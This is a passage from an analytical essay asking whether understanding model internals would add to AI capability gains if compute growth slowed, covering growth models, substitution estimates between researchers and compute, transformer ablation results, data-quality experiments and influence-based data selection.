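C = B × min(A, T) × T

Let B start at 1, with A and T at 100, so that C is 10,000 as before. If T is frozen, raising A achieves nothing, so researchers have a strong incentive to work on B instead. A tenfold improvement in B raises C to 100,000, the same as in the standard model. The rate of progress then depends on how hard B is to improve. If researchers could improve B threefold a year, a freeze would not slow algorithmic progress. If B improved half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the gain would be about 1.7-fold a year.

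Some evidence suggests that researchers can find useful ideas with little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong models whose developers described their training in detail. He estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper and found that about half the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. The experiments that produced the transformer ran on one machine with eight of the chips available in 2017.

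Barnett probably understates how much compute innovation takes, because he counts only the published experiments that introduced each idea. That leaves out most failed attempts and much of the later work that showed the idea would hold up in large runs. He also finds that, excluding ideas that needed almost no compute, the compute behind new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports contrary research, which finds that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer fits both findings if inventing it took little compute but validating it took a lot.

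In 9 of Barnett's 36 cases, the experiments used almost no compute because the new method was mathematically equivalent to the old one and only ran faster. Researchers didn't need to train a model to check that the results would be the same, though they did need many chips for brief tests. These methods relied on knowledge of arithmetic and hardware, not of what trained networks learn. An insight from interpretability usually changes the model that training produces, so researchers can rarely test it without a training run.

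Algorithms could also keep improving on frozen hardware if AI systems did more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in training compute or human staff. They estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which implies a gain of about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, though they think the effect is getting stronger. Since 9% is below the 15% threshold, algorithms would for now keep improving with compute and staff frozen, but more and more slowly. Their 15%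 estimate relies on the standard model, so scale-biased progress would make the outlook worse.

### How a slowdown changes the shares

Algorithms can supply a larger share of the gains without contributing more to them. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which lets us divide the credit. The natural logarithms of 4 and 3 are 1.39 and 1.10, which sum to 2.48. Algorithms therefore supply 1.10 out of 2.48, or 44% of the gains.

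The share of algorithmic gains that comes from understanding models is unknown, so the table uses 5% in every case as an illustration. It compares present growth with a slowdown in which compute grows 1.5-fold a year, close to the rate that better chips alone would provide.

| | Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | Compute 1.5×, algorithms 3× | Compute 1.5×, algorithms 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 12× | 4.5× | 2.25× |
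| Algorithms' share of gains | 44% | 73% | 50% |
| Understanding's share of gains | 2.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Effective compute that understanding adds each year | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, understanding's share of capability gains rises by about two-thirds, but its absolute contribution doesn't change. If that rate slows to 1.5-fold, its share still rises slightly, while its absolute contribution falls by about 63%. Understanding doesn't make any capability arrive sooner in either case. So, at least while understanding supplies a constant 5% of algorithmic gains, its rising share doesn't show that interpretability has become more dangerous.

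Whether understanding's share of algorithmic gains stays constant matters more than its size. If the share were 10% instead of 5%, every figure for understanding would roughly double and the pattern would be the same. But if algorithmic progress slows to 1.5-fold a year, understanding would have to supply about 13.5% of algorithmic gains, instead of 5%, to keep its absolute contribution from falling. Anyone who expects a slowdown to make interpretability a bigger source of capability gains needs a reason to expect an increase of that size.

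Algorithmic progress would probably slow down too, since researchers need compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that λ/β, the ratio in their model of algorithmic growth to experimental compute growth, is 0.95 at OpenAI. With that ratio, if experimental compute grows 1.5-fold a year, algorithms eventually improve about 1.5-fold a year. Including a research staff that grows 1.6-fold a year gives almost the same figure.

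The change would be gradual, however, because algorithms would still be improving quickly when compute slowed, and would slow down themselves as ideas became harder to find. If experiments don't duplicate one another (λ = 1), algorithms that were improving threefold a year would be improving about twofold a year after one year and 1.7-fold after two. Their share of the gains would start at 73%, fall to about 63% after one year and 57% after two, and end up near 50%. The increase in their share would be largest just after the slowdown began, when observers would be most likely to notice it, and would then mostly disappear.

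All these figures assume C = A × T. In the scale-biased model, once algorithms have overtaken compute, further algorithmic improvements add nothing until more hardware is available. Understanding models would then contribute nothing, in relative or absolute terms, except through insights that also work in small runs.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Understanding could supply more than a constant 5% if it replaced experiments that developers no longer had the compute to run. This depends on how well researchers' thinking can substitute for compute. If understanding a network lets researchers predict the results of a large run from a small one, it can replace some compute. But if every promising idea still needs a large test run, more thinking only adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

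Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They wrote research effort F as a combination of experimental compute E and labour L:

F = (wE^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. Researchers and compute can replace each other when σ is above 1, but both are necessary when it is below 1, and at 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions.

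The effect of σ is clearest if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. The table shows how research effort changes if a slowdown halves the number of experiments, and how much two kinds of help would then achieve. The figure of 2.58 is one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

| | Inputs replace each other (σ = 2.58) | Inputs need each other (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 1.00 | 1.00 |
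| Half as many experiments | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Half as many experiments, researchers twice as productive | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| Half as many experiments, each twice as informative | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If understanding mainly makes researchers more productive, it helps a lot when inputs can replace each other and not at all when they can't. If it makes each experiment more informative, it helps in both cases, and most when experiments are the bottleneck. Even when inputs can replace each other, a slowdown doesn't raise the absolute gain from making researchers more productive. Doubling their productivity would have added 0.47 to research effort before the slowdown and adds 0.42 afterwards, although the later gain is a larger proportion of a smaller total.

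Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper over the period while wages rose. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, researchers and compute are probably good substitutes. On this measure σ was 2.58, which means they replace each other easily.

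But experiments need more compute as models grow, because a test one-hundredth the size of the largest run gets bigger when that run does. So in another version, Whitfill and Wu replaced experimental compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the frontier. They defined this as x times experimental compute divided by training compute, where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run at one-thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. In this version σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

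Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings "inconclusive". The main unresolved question is whether the compute needed for experiments grows with the size of the largest training run. The estimate near zero is more relevant if it does, and the evidence for easy substitution is more relevant if small experiments are enough.

The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experimental compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption also means that the number of frontier experiments changes only through x, and that training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. The result then depends almost entirely on how staff numbers moved with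 relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu restricted the sample to 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the threshold between substitutes and complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but for this question 0.89 and 2.58 give opposite answers.

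If compute and researchers were strong complements, so that research needed them in nearly fixed proportions, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck long ago, because compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of frontier experiments, which has grown far less than compute.

Even mild complementarity between researchers and compute eventually limits how much extra research effort can speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 research note that Forethought describes as rough, considers the case ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), in which an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold on a fixed stock of compute. Perfect understanding of AI models would face the same limit if it worked only by making researchers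 better. That limit is still far above any speedup interpretability has produced so far.

Researchers still lack a good estimate. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the whole debate rests on shaky data, which experiments would do the most to improve. Cunningham and colleagues say an ideal experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that this would be expensive. They suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) says only that experimental compute "could be" a strong complement to research labour, and leaves compute bottlenecks out of its model.

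### Moving compute between uses

Developers can respond to a slowdown by moving compute between final training runs, experiments and customers. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to things other than final training runs, which shows how much room developers have. The estimate is based on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and $1 billion on research compute, with the $1 billion covering one year of a cost spread over several. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. It estimated that the final runs behind GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other releases cost about $500 million.

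The estimate is rough, but the conclusion is fairly safe. Epoch AI thought that GPT-4.5 probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. But Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

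A developer whose total compute stopped growing could therefore still enlarge its final run for a while by running fewer experiments. Suppose it has 100 units, with 90 for experiments and 10 for the final run. An even split would make the final run five times larger and cut experiments by 44%. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, with λ/β at 0.95, algorithms would eventually be only about 57% as efficient as they would otherwise be. Effective compute would still end up about 2.9 times higher, a one-time gain equivalent to about five months of progress at twelvefold a year.

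Moving compute from experiments into final runs would also hurt black-box search. With 44% less experimental compute, a developer can try 44% fewer variants of the same size, or run smaller trials that are less reliable. Methods that predict which variants will fail would then become more valuable, and understanding models may be one of them. But OpenAI's current split is a reason for some caution about the calculation. If moving compute into final runs helped that much, OpenAI would probably have done it already, unless its experiments have benefits the growth model leaves out, such as preventing an expensive final run from failing.

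The opposite happens if the final run stops growing while total compute continues to grow. A shortage of text or a rule limiting the size of training runs could cause this. If the developer in the example kept its final run at 10 units while its total compute doubled to 200, its compute for experiments would rise from 90 to 190. It could then test far more variants, many at or near full size, and would have less need to extrapolate from small runs. These conditions are close to ideal for black-box search. Researchers would gain less from understanding that helps them predict how a method will scale, because they could try the method at full scale.

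OpenAI did something like this in 2025. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and development spending on compute rose to a projected $9 billion that year. OpenAI chose the smaller run for commercial reasons, because scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time than it thought it had.

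Customers also compete with researchers for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, but the share that went to research and development fell to about half, from nearly three-quarters of compute spending in 2024. Research compute therefore grew only about 2.7-fold. In a slowdown, a company that depends on revenue might give customers priority, and experiments would then slow more than total compute. AI agents that do research need chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

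Because experiments use so much compute, even a modest improvement in choosing them would be valuable. If the developer with 100 units could skip one experiment in ten without missing anything useful, it would save 9 units, almost enough to double its final run. Understanding could raise capability this way without producing a new algorithm, and the saving would appear in the statistics as a larger training run. A developer can also avoid experiments by knowing what works without knowing why. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's larger share of spending on final runs fits that explanation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and most of MiniMax's difference disappears if its video models are left out.

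## Measurements of where past efficiency gains came from

Even with little compute, researchers could make improvements that don't depend on larger training runs, so past gains from such improvements are a rough guide to what would happen in a slowdown. They have tried to measure these gains by analysing published models and by training small ones themselves.

### A 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the estimate that most later researchers have tried to explain. They gathered scores measuring how well 231 language models published since 2012 predict the next word in standard collections of text. They then modeled each score using the model's size, the amount of training data and the publication date. They counted any improvement associated with the date, after accounting for size and data, as algorithmic progress.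 By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14 months.

At that rate, algorithms would have improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, because their data include no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Few people trained language models with very large amounts of compute in 2014, so there is little to compare today's models with.

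The researchers also found that algorithms' share of the improvement fell, while the rate of algorithmic progress didn't clearly fall and may have risen slightly. Their test for changes in the rate was weak, though, and could easily have missed a modest one. They calculated the share by averaging each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the changes could have happened. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only about 7% of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-3. The researchers think the share fell mainly because spending on compute grew rapidly. If compute growth slowed, the share could rise again without faster algorithmic progress.

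The 2024 estimate of the rate may be far off. Epoch AI's review of software progress, by one of the researchers behind that estimate, notes that the equation treats every laboratory's software as equally good in a given year, which is clearly false. Correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower, or make it faster. The review's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The review's estimate includes gains from post-training (later stages of training such as reinforcement learning), which the 2024 estimate leaves out.

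GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain implies about a millionfold difference in efficiency. According to the review, better algorithms are an implausible explanation for a gain that large, since the two models' designs don't look very different on paper.

### Taking the transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments to look for the missing gains. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retrained the model. For each variant, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts text better.

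Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that rescales the network's internal values. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain. Changing the schedule for how fast the network learns made less than a 5% difference.

The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with four older components, which should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one if the separate gains multiplied. It needed only 1.33 times as much according to curves fitted across many model sizes, or 2.7 times as much when comparing individual runs. In the comparison with the LSTM, the separate gains implied a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. The researchers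 compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. An insight into one component, whether from interpretability or elsewhere, may likewise look more valuable when tested separately than it turns out to be in a developer's full recipe.

Estimates for improvements that were too hard to test in small models came from other papers. These were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs (in which only a few parts of the network process each token), 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

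Most of the rest comes from larger runs. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the loss of both, above a floor that no model can get below, falls as a power of compute. Tenfold more compute removed about 14% of the remaining excess loss for an LSTM and 19% for a modern transformer. If α_T and α_L are the exponents for the transformer and the LSTM, and C is the transformer's training compute, then

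transformer's advantage ∝ C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 each time its training run gets ten times larger.

Another improvement that depends on scale is Chinchilla's rule of enlarging the model and its training data by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, developers following their rule would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as much data. The two rules give similar results for some smaller runs, but the older rule wastes more compute as runs grow.

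| Change | Gain at a typical 2023 budget | Share of the gains (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes that depend on scale therefore supply 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. These figures come from a revised version of their paper. The original, which MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises, gave 91% for a larger 2025 budget.

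The 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times the 3,360-fold total, and the researchers suggest that better data, imprecise exponents or many small innovations could explain the difference. The gap is larger over the period they consider, because they treat the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. An eight-month halving time over the full 11 years gives about 90,000-fold, nearly 30 times the 3,360-fold total. Both estimates are so uncertain that the gap is little help in judging which is closer to the true gain.

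### How far to trust the scaling curves

The main result extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP from much smaller experiments. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Epoch AI, reviewing the earlier version, called this kind of extrapolation "heroically" long. The 1.3 × 10²² FLOP figure is the trend for notable models in general, but GPT-4 used more than a thousand times as much.

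Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such a distance. When the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain throughout, so the finding about shares is more robust than the estimate of the total.

The comparison may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because people spent years working out how to train transformers at each size and few have done this for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The researchers calculated the figure for Chinchilla's rule from published formulas rather than measuring it in experiments. They assumed that developers had followed the older rule, which they can't confirm for many models.

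Estimates of the efficiency gain from the transformer also conflict. Ho and colleagues used published results to estimate a gain of about 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues found 352-fold at a similar size. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues assumed the same scaling exponents for every design, which rules out an advantage that keeps growing with scale. An OpenAI study of a translation task, which Ho and colleagues cite, found a 61-fold gain. Nobody has trained a large LSTM to check, and there is no commercial reason to.

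### What a fixed budget would have gained

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade for someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP. Chips following Moore's law, which doubles every two years, would have improved 32-fold over ten years. By this estimate, developers of very small models have gained less from new algorithms than from better hardware.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same comparison for a larger run. Using the figures from the original version of the paper, it estimates a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 if compute followed its actual path and a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 in the second. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the progress would have happened without the growth in compute.

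Most of that half comes from a single event, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. For a developer who had already switched, the improvements that help at any scale add up to about 2.6-fold. Over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that is about 17% a year, excluding better data and post-training, which is much less than the 1.5-fold a year that the earlier growth calculations used for slow algorithmic progress. Even 2.6-fold may be too high, because most of it seems to come from mixture-of-experts designs, and Forethought cites later research in which their advantage also grows with scale. One paper estimates this advantage at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another at 20-fold at 10²⁰, so its exact size is unclear. If these papers are right, a developer at 10¹⁸ FLOP might have gained less than 2-fold from these designs.

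Much of what looks like steady invention could therefore come from growth in compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, transformers of unchanged design seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer from the start of the period. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the apparent improvement over LSTMs would be about 15% a year. An observer might think researchers had run out of ideas, even though the slowdown came entirely from slower growth in compute.

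Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would slow the discovery of improvements as well as their use. An idea whose advantage grows with scale may look mediocre in a small run, or even worse than the existing method, so researchers may drop it. Forethought adds that large runs make good ideas easier to recognise. For example, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, but at a small scale a researcher would have needed to build it well and notice a modest gain.

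The inference is reasonable, but the transformer only partly supports it, because its growing advantage over the LSTM was already visible in the small runs. Researchers can sometimes spot a scale-dependent improvement by plotting results at several small sizes, without a large run or any knowledge of the network's internals. This kind of method takes little compute, and interpretability would have to predict what will scale better than it does to be useful for that purpose.

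Forethought also gives a reason why past gains may be a poor guide to future ones. If larger training runs make new algorithms useful, a field whose compute stopped growing at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP might find far more to improve than one that stopped at 10¹⁸. There is no data on this yet.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues used the same dataset in all their experiments, so they could not measure what better data contributed. Some people think better data accounts for most of the progress.

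In August 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that training data explains why Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, performs far better than Llama 2 from 2023 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge thinks this data prepared Qwen3 for the kinds of tasks models are tested on. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no one tests.

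Millidge says he is relying on experience and offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3 also had more data and more developed post-training than Llama 2, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of better data. As a test, he proposed training an old and a new model design on both old and new data with the same compute.

A team ran a larger version of this test in September 2026. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, with recipes running from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset was much larger and was selected from the whole web using a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. The team trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP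 and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains overlapped, so the 2025 recipe and data together improved on their 2019 counterparts by roughly 15-fold over the six years (about 1.57-fold a year), not the 44-fold that comes from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. Data contributed more than recipes whichever is credited first. If data is first, it was worth 12-fold and recipes 1.25-fold; if recipes are first, data was worth 4-fold and recipes 3.7-fold.

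This seems to contradict the 3-fold gain for data that Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers because the two figures measure different things. The 3-fold gain is the typical spread between older web datasets in an earlier comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The reported gain for the new dataset introduced with that comparison was 10-fold, and the 2025 dataset in the crossed experiment is newer still. Gundlach and colleagues also measure progress by loss, which is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on the test text. A model trained on textbooks will predict textbooks well and forum posts badly. Benchmarks avoid that problem by giving every model the same questions, but models score better when their training data resembles those questions. For example, a 2020 dataset that added medical papers, patents and legal opinions did worse than the 2019 one in the crossed experiment,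 perhaps because such text helps little with easy multiple-choice questions.

So the 12-fold gain partly measures how well recent datasets suit this kind of test. The experiment also understates the value of newer recipes, as the team acknowledges. Many innovations in model design let developers train on more chips, for longer or with longer texts, without the run failing, and these don't help at 10¹⁹ FLOP. A developer limited to small runs wouldn't benefit from them either, so the omission matters less for judging a slowdown.

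The best evidence about fixed budgets in larger models is a comparison in Epoch AI's review. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this required software to improve 2- to 5-fold a year. That is far above the 17% that remains after the transformer in the ablation experiments, and data and post-training probably explain most of the difference.

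Some of that gain may depend on other people's larger models, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a big one (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. The saving looks that large partly because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps cheaper models catch up with the frontier but doesn't give the frontier new capabilities, so it would eventually stop producing gains if the largest models stopped improving.

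Epoch AI concludes that data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but that neither fully explains the measured efficiency gains. It leans towards data as the explanation for the year before its review, because capabilities improved that year although training compute grew little. That year is about the closest frontier models have come to a slowdown in compute scaling. But OpenAI's research compute kept growing, so the year is better evidence about the effects of a cap on the size of training runs than about the effects of a chip shortage.

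### The compute behind past ideas

Fixed compute budgets also limit which ideas researchers can find. In Barnett's catalogue of innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the compute needed to find each one varies widely, even among those that mattered most.

| Innovation | What it changed | Compute for the original experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The network's basic design | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
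| Rotary position embedding (2021) | How the network represents word order | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| Line-level de-duplication (2019) | Removes repeated lines from web text | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Chinchilla's rule (2022) | Balance of model size and data | 1 × 10²³ |
| Annealing on high-quality data (2024) | Uses the best text at the end of training | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Reduces the memory a model needs when running | 1.6 × 10²³ |

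The two innovations behind 88% of the gains in the ablation study are at opposite ends of this list. The transformer's original experiments used some of the least compute in the catalogue. Chinchilla's rule took about 2,600 times as much, because DeepMind had to train many models of different sizes to see how the best balance between model size and training data shifted. A developer with little compute could have invented the transformer but probably not Chinchilla's rule, at least by DeepMind's method.

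New architectures also take more compute to develop than they used to. The 2024 example took almost 4,000 times as much as the transformer. Barnett projects that if the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding those that need almost no compute. Innovations may not need that much, though, because researchers who had plenty of compute had little reason to use less. Barnett thinks that under scarcity they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and perhaps look for different kinds of ideas. This is an informal version of the directed-change argument from the growth models.

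We can learn very little about data from the catalogue. Only four of the 36 innovations concern data or tokens, and two of those are ways of splitting text into tokens. Companies also publish less about their data than about their architectures. Barnett counts innovations without measuring how much each one improved the models, so most of the gains could have come from a few innovations that took a lot of compute to develop, even though half took little.

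### Data selection and architecture in a slowdown

For developers short of compute, data selection has a better record than newer recipes. In small runs, it improved models at least as much as newer recipes did, so developers don't have to wait for larger runs to benefit. It also seems to account for much of the progress in models of a fixed size.

The advantage of filtered data may depend on training runs staying small. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with and without filters that remove poor text. With little compute, the filtered data was better. But when models were large enough and trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample beat all five filters tested. Large models could learn something even from documents whose words were in random order.

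Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all of Common Crawl, about 240 trillion tokens, could become better than training on a filtered version once training compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP. They extrapolated from samples at least 24,000 times smaller, so the figure is very rough. It is about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Developers would reach it in about five and a half years if compute grew fourfold a year, but in almost 19 years if it grew 1.5-fold. The prediction applies Sutton's argument to data and, like his argument, depends on compute growth, so the slower compute grows, the longer choosing data carefully remains worthwhile.

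A shortage of text would instead make general-purpose filters less valuable. Developers with plenty of chips but not enough text would have to train on the same text repeatedly, and Mohri and colleagues found that discarding text does harm under those conditions. A developer might still gain from deciding how often to use each document or what new data to produce. Any use of interpretability to select data would likewise be worth more if chips ran short than if text did.

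The outlook for new architectures is worse in a chip shortage. Since the transformer, new designs have done little for small training runs, and the biggest gains have come from designs whose advantage increases with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may, like past progress, depend on rare, fundamentally new architectures. Researchers could find one during a slowdown, since the transformer's inventors needed only eight chips, but its advantage would not increase until compute grew again.

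These measurements don't record how researchers came up with their ideas. The 12-fold gain from data includes filters that people designed by looking at bad web pages and filters that they kept because the resulting models scored higher. Insight into how networks process language could account for much or very little of the transformer's 352-fold gain. Much of the work on datasets resembles black-box search, because a team can train a model on each candidate dataset and keep the best one. If understanding did contribute to past gains at fixed compute, it had the most room to do so in data selection, where researchers could also make progress by trial and error.

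## Experiments that use model internals to improve models

Experiments can directly test whether insight into a model helps improve it, which is rarely clear from the record of past gains. In a good experiment, researchers look inside a trained model, use what they find to change its data, its design or the compute needed to run it, and compare the result with an unchanged model given the same budget. A stricter test also compares it with a change that required no knowledge of the internals, such as a text filter or a few million extra parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). Few published experiments include this comparison, and in those that do, the simpler change often does well.

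### Scoring data by its influence

The most direct way to use a model's internals to choose data is to estimate how much each training document affects it. With a method called influence functions, a developer first picks a measure f to improve, such as the model's loss on a set of maths problems. The developer calculates the gradient of f, which records how f would change if each parameter moved slightly. For every training document z, a second gradient records how training on that document would move the parameters. The influence score combines the two:

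influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the document, and H is the Hessian, a table of the training loss's second derivatives for every pair of parameters. If f is a loss, a negative score means giving the document slightly more weight in training would lower f, so the developer should want more text like it.

This takes a lot of compute because the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) applied one such approximation to a small problem, cleaning the data that teaches a "reward model" which answers people prefer. By one estimate, 20% to 40% of such data is noisy. Removing the examples scored as harmful produced better reward models.

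*Under the Influence* (2026) found that influence scores were higher, on average, for the training examples that had taught a model a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The researchers trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text with the examples of that pattern or fact removed. The second model mostly failed to learn what was missing, which showed that the removed examples had taught it to the first. The training runs were very small, at a few billion tokens.

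A harder question is whether choosing data by influence produces a better model than other selection methods. DsDm (Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry, 2024) selects data using datamodels, simple functions that predict a model's behavior from the list of its training examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites DsDm and later work as evidence that resemblance to good text is a poor guide for choosing training data. In models of 125 million to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing web text for its resemblance to a trusted reference collection did no better than choosing at random.

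More recently, *GRASP* (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on equal-sized subsets of web text, each picked by a different method. Early in training, the subset picked by influence gave lower training losses than the others at the same steps. This is weak evidence of a better model, because losses on different text are hard to compare.

Influence scores also measure only what text has contributed so far. Text that taught a model to do simple sums may score highly but be useless once the model can do them, while text that has contributed nothing may become useful after the model has learned the basics. Matlin and colleagues therefore reject the rule that developers should give the most weight to the most influential text. They want researchers to work out why some documents help, turn the reason into a general criterion, and test it on new data. Unlike a ranking, which is only useful for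 the run that produced it, such a criterion could be reused for many runs.

### Scoring data by what happens inside the model

In *AttentionInfluence*, Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company ByteDance used a signal that takes less compute. Transformers contain many attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Interpretability researchers had found that a few of these, called retrieval heads, look up information earlier in the text and copy it. Hua and colleagues guessed that text that makes heavy use of these heads would teach a model to reason.

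They first gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters 800 lookup puzzles and identified the 5% of heads that did the most copying. Then they ran the model over every document twice, once normally and once with those heads switched off, and calculated

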